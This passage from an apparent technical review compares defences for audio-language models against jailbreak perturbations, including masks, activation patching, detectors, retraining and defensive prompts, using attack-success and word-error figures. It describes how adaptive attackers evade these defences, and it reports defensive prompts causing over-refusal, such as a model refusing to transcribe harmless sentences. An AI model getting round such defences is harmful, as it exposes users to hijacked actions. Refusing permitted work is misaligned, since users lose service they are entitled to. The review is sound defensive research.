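Because the ratio counts only transcription, the mask may not protect emotion, music or other sounds. An operator could include those tasks in it:

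score of a bin = effect on stopping jailbreaks ÷ (effect on transcription + effect on recognising emotion + effect on naming sounds)

The effects would have to be on the same scale, or the largest would dominate the sum. Such a mask is untested and may leave too few useful bins. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Jin and colleagues needed all 128 bins to defend against reworded requests, so a mask could not help there.

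Knowing the pattern helps an attacker a lot. On LLaMA-Omni, ALMGuard cut the success rate of attacks that add a noise segment from 78.1% to 2.9%. When the attacker included the pattern while computing the noise, about two thirds of the attacks succeeded. The simple purifiers did slightly worse in the same test.

An operator could do the same with ordinary noise, adding it only in the bins that matter least for speech. But an attacker could then put the perturbation in the bins without noise. This is a smaller problem for ALMGuard, because its pattern can work without covering the perturbation.

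### Repairing the model's internal values

Djanibekov and colleagues' activation patching replaces only some of the model's internal values. These values, called activations, are the outputs of the network's many small units. The method takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the incoming recording and store the activations.
2. Denoise the recording, run the model on the result and store those activations too.
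3. For each unit, average the size of the difference between the two over the length of the recording.
4. Replace the activations of the units with the largest averages, for example the top 5%, with those from the denoised version, and let the model answer.

Patching is based on the idea that a perturbation works mainly through a small share of very sensitive units. If so, the other 95% can keep the detail of the original recording. The table compares patching in the audio encoder, patching in the language model, and using the denoised recording directly, all on Qwen2-Audio.

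| Defence | WER, test-clean | WER, test-other | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser alone | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of the encoder | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of the language model | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |
| Patching 20% of the language model | 3.66% | 6.69% | 6.83 |

Patching 5% of the language model's activations recovered a third of the accuracy lost to the denoiser on test-clean and all of the lost judge score. Patching the encoder recovered more accuracy on test-clean but only about a quarter of the lost judge score. Patching 20% of the language model gave slightly more word errors on test-clean than the denoiser alone, so the share of patched units is a strength setting that needs testing.

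Patching can still remove sounds that users ask about. A harmless recording contains no perturbation, so the units with the largest differences are those that respond to whatever the denoiser changed most. If the denoiser deleted the sound of a smoke alarm, patching might overwrite the units that had responded to it. The average judge score barely changed, which suggests this was uncommon, but Djanibekov and colleagues don't give separate scores for speech, music and other sounds.

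The security evidence is weaker than the evidence on cost, because patching stopped up to 99% of attacks only when it used clean copies from before the attack. A deployer would have a denoised copy instead, which may be good enough, since the denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of the same attacks. But with 5% patching, 95% of the activations would still come from the perturbed recording, and any perturbation left in the denoised copy would affect the other 5%.

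Djanibekov and colleagues also computed the attacks against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about patching could try to spread the perturbation's effect over many units, so that replacing 5% of them would do little, or look for a perturbation that survives the denoiser, as Sadasivan and colleagues' recorded attack did at most settings of spectral gating. An operator should therefore repeat the attack test with denoised copies and with perturbations computed against the whole defence before committing to the extra model runs that patching needs.

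### Purifying only some recordings

A detector could decide which recordings to purify and let the others through unaltered. The detector would not have to be accurate enough to justify blocking people, because a false alarm would cost the user some sound quality and not the whole request. If it flags a share f of harmless recordings and a share d of attacks, the price of each stopped attack changes by a simple factor:

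price with detector = price of purifying everything × f ÷ d

Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless recordings and 80% of attacks, and only flagged recordings are purified. This multiplies the word errors per stopped attack by 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or one sixteenth. Added noise on Qwen2-Audio caused about 16,800 word errors per stopped attack when one request in 10,000 was an attack, and this detector would lower that to about 1,050. The average rise in word error rate would fall from 5.3 points to 0.26. But average attack success would rise from 21.1% to 27.4%, because a fifth of the attacks would reach the model unpurified.

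The averages hide differences between users. People whose recordings set off the detector would still lose the full 5.3 points, or more if they are already hard to understand. A detector that tended to flag unusual voices or cheap microphones would impose this loss on the same users every day.

Such a detector is hard to build, and the guard model that Feng and colleagues tested would be a poor choice. In one of their attacks, the attacker tried 20 versions of each harmful request, varying features such as language, accent, emotion and speed, and succeeded if any version worked. The guard lowered the success rate only from 45.8% to 44.1%, so it stopped about 4% of the attacks that would have succeeded. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 percentage points. With those figures, f ÷ d would be more than three, and purifying all audio would burden ordinary users less than purifying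 only what the guard flags.

This comparison puts the guard at a disadvantage because it classifies requests as harmful or harmless and does not check the sound for perturbations. Everyday requests would also probably trigger it less often than the benchmark's did. Still, an operator should measure both f and d on the attacks it expects before relying on any detector.

Hussain and colleagues' method of comparing transcripts before and after a transformation suits perturbations that make a recogniser output the attacker's command, because those change the transcript. A jailbreak perturbation may leave the spoken words alone and change only the model's answer. Whisper still transcribed most of the words in Djanibekov and colleagues' perturbed prompts correctly, so comparing transcripts could miss many of those attacks.

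An operator could also choose which recording to use based on the type of request. A speech denoiser does the most damage to questions about music and background sound, so the assistant could use the original recording for those and the purified version for the rest. It would first have to interpret the purified version to find out what the user wants, then run the model again on the original if the question is about a sound. If such questions make up one request in twenty, few requests would take longer.

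If the assistant skips purification for questions about sounds, an attacker could get an unpurified recording to the model by including such a question. The operator could limit the harm by blocking purchases, messages and other actions whenever the model receives the original recording, but this would not stop jailbreaks that only require a text answer. There seems to be no published test of this approach on an assistant.

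### Training on purified audio

Retraining takes more effort, but it lets a model learn what purified speech sounds like. Olivier and Raj's noise training recovered most of the accuracy that DeepSpeech2 lost to added noise. Iwamoto and colleagues got more mixed results on denoised speech, which may be due to which parts of the system they retrained.

Retraining recovered most of the loss for their simpler recogniser, which learned directly from the sound's spectrum, but little of it with WavLM as the encoder. They kept WavLM fixed and retrained only the layers after it. If WavLM had already encoded a distorted consonant incorrectly, the later layers could do little to correct it. Many audio-language models also use a pretrained encoder, so an operator who retrained only the language model might see similarly small gains.

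Mixing in some of the original audio worked much better than retraining the recogniser, and doing both gave the same 4.3% error rate as mixing alone. Retraining the denoiser to help the recogniser worked best. It reduced the error rate to 3.9% without any mixing, and mixing in a tenth of the original audio lowered it only to 3.8%.

The retrained denoiser is also more promising for security than a heavy mixture because it needs little or none of the original audio, though it leaves more noise in the speech than the first denoiser did. If it treated a perturbation like ordinary noise, it would reduce the perturbation by about 12 dB, twice as much as a half-and-half mixture. But training that rewards accurate transcription does not reward removing a perturbation that leaves the words intact. The operator would have to include attacked recordings in the training and then test the denoiser on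 new attacked recordings.

Retraining a denoiser this way requires access to the recogniser's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial voice service don't have. Retraining an audio-language model only to transcribe purified speech could make it worse at recognising emotion and music, so the training set would have to cover every task that has a limit.

Noise training can make a model perform worse on clean speech. This matters less if the operator purifies every recording, because the model then never receives clean speech. It still matters if a detector lets most recordings through unaltered. There seem to be no published results for an audio-language model retrained on purified audio.

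A related option is to train the speech model on the attacks themselves. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Alexos and others in which training a speech model on harmful recordings with computed perturbations made it safer than standard safety training did. Feng and colleagues warn that such training is expensive, and it would need repeating when the underlying model changes.

### Leaving the audio alone

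Defensive prompts and guard models don't reduce sound quality, but they increase refusals. Feng and colleagues' guard raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%, and their defensive prompt raised them to 46.1%. The test counted only refusals, so it would miss answers that were unhelpful in other ways.

Refusals can also appear as transcription errors. Jin and colleagues tested a prompt called Self-Reminder, which tells the model twice to be responsible, and another defence that shows it two examples of refusing a harmful request. On Qwen2-Audio, Self-Reminder raised the word error rate on audiobook recordings from 6.85% to 33.12%, and the refusal examples raised it to 15.83%. Jin and colleagues suspect the model was refusing to transcribe harmless sentences. On Lyra-Base, neither defence raised the rate by more than 0.2 points.

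The effect on answers also depended heavily on the model. The table shows average attack success over the six attacks, followed by the judge score on harmless speech questions.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 52.5%, 6.25 | 27.6%, 5.64 | 37.6%, 6.16 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 48.2%, 4.95 | 35.0%, 4.50 | 18.2%, 3.41 |
| Lyra-Base | 29.0%, 2.81 | 13.9%, 2.91 | 9.1%, 2.82 |
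| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.9%, 7.26 | 24.5%, 7.49 | 21.5%, 7.71 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal examples lowered attack success by 15 points and raised the judge score, beating all three simple purifiers on both measures. On LLaMA-Omni, the same examples stopped far more attacks than any simple purifier but lowered answer quality by 1.5 points. An operator should try a prompt before a purifier, because a prompt takes minutes to install and may barely reduce answer quality.

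Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, compared defensive prompts with filters that check the model's answer before the user receives it. They ran eight kinds of attack, along with plain harmful requests, on twelve models, including GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Average attack success was 53.7% with no defence, 34.1% with the best prompt, AdaShield, and 35.7% with the best filter, LLaMA-Guard. On 455 spoken multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, AdaShield lowered accuracy by up to 6.3%, while the filters had little effect.

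The filters affect ordinary use so little because they never alter the recording or the model, and ordinary answers pass through unchanged. However, a live assistant has to check its words before speaking them, which adds delay. A filter also can't protect the user of a hijacked assistant if the resulting action looks innocent. For example, it would allow "Your payment has been sent" even if a hidden signal had triggered the payment. Asking the user to confirm payments would help more.

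The refusal test for any defence should include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of a defence that detects warning signs in a model's internal values, uses a spoken version of XSTest, a collection of such requests. It reports the refusal rate and the change from the undefended model, which separates the effect of the defence from the model's existing caution. It counts refusals by matching stock phrases, so it could miss a politely worded evasion.

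Purifiers and prompts also stop different attacks, so an operator may want a mild form of each. On Qwen2-Audio, adding noise as a defence cut the success rate of attacks that add a noise segment from 86.4% to 3.7%, while the refusal examples cut it only to 64.6%. The examples worked better against reworded requests, cutting their success rate from 45.0% to 15.4%, compared with 40.4% for noise. Jin and colleagues did not test a purifier and a prompt together. If their effects on word error rate added up, downsampling plus the refusal examples would raise Qwen2-Audio's rate by about ten points, nine of them from the examples. On Qwen2.5-Omni, neither defence lowered the judge score, so the combination looks much more promising there.
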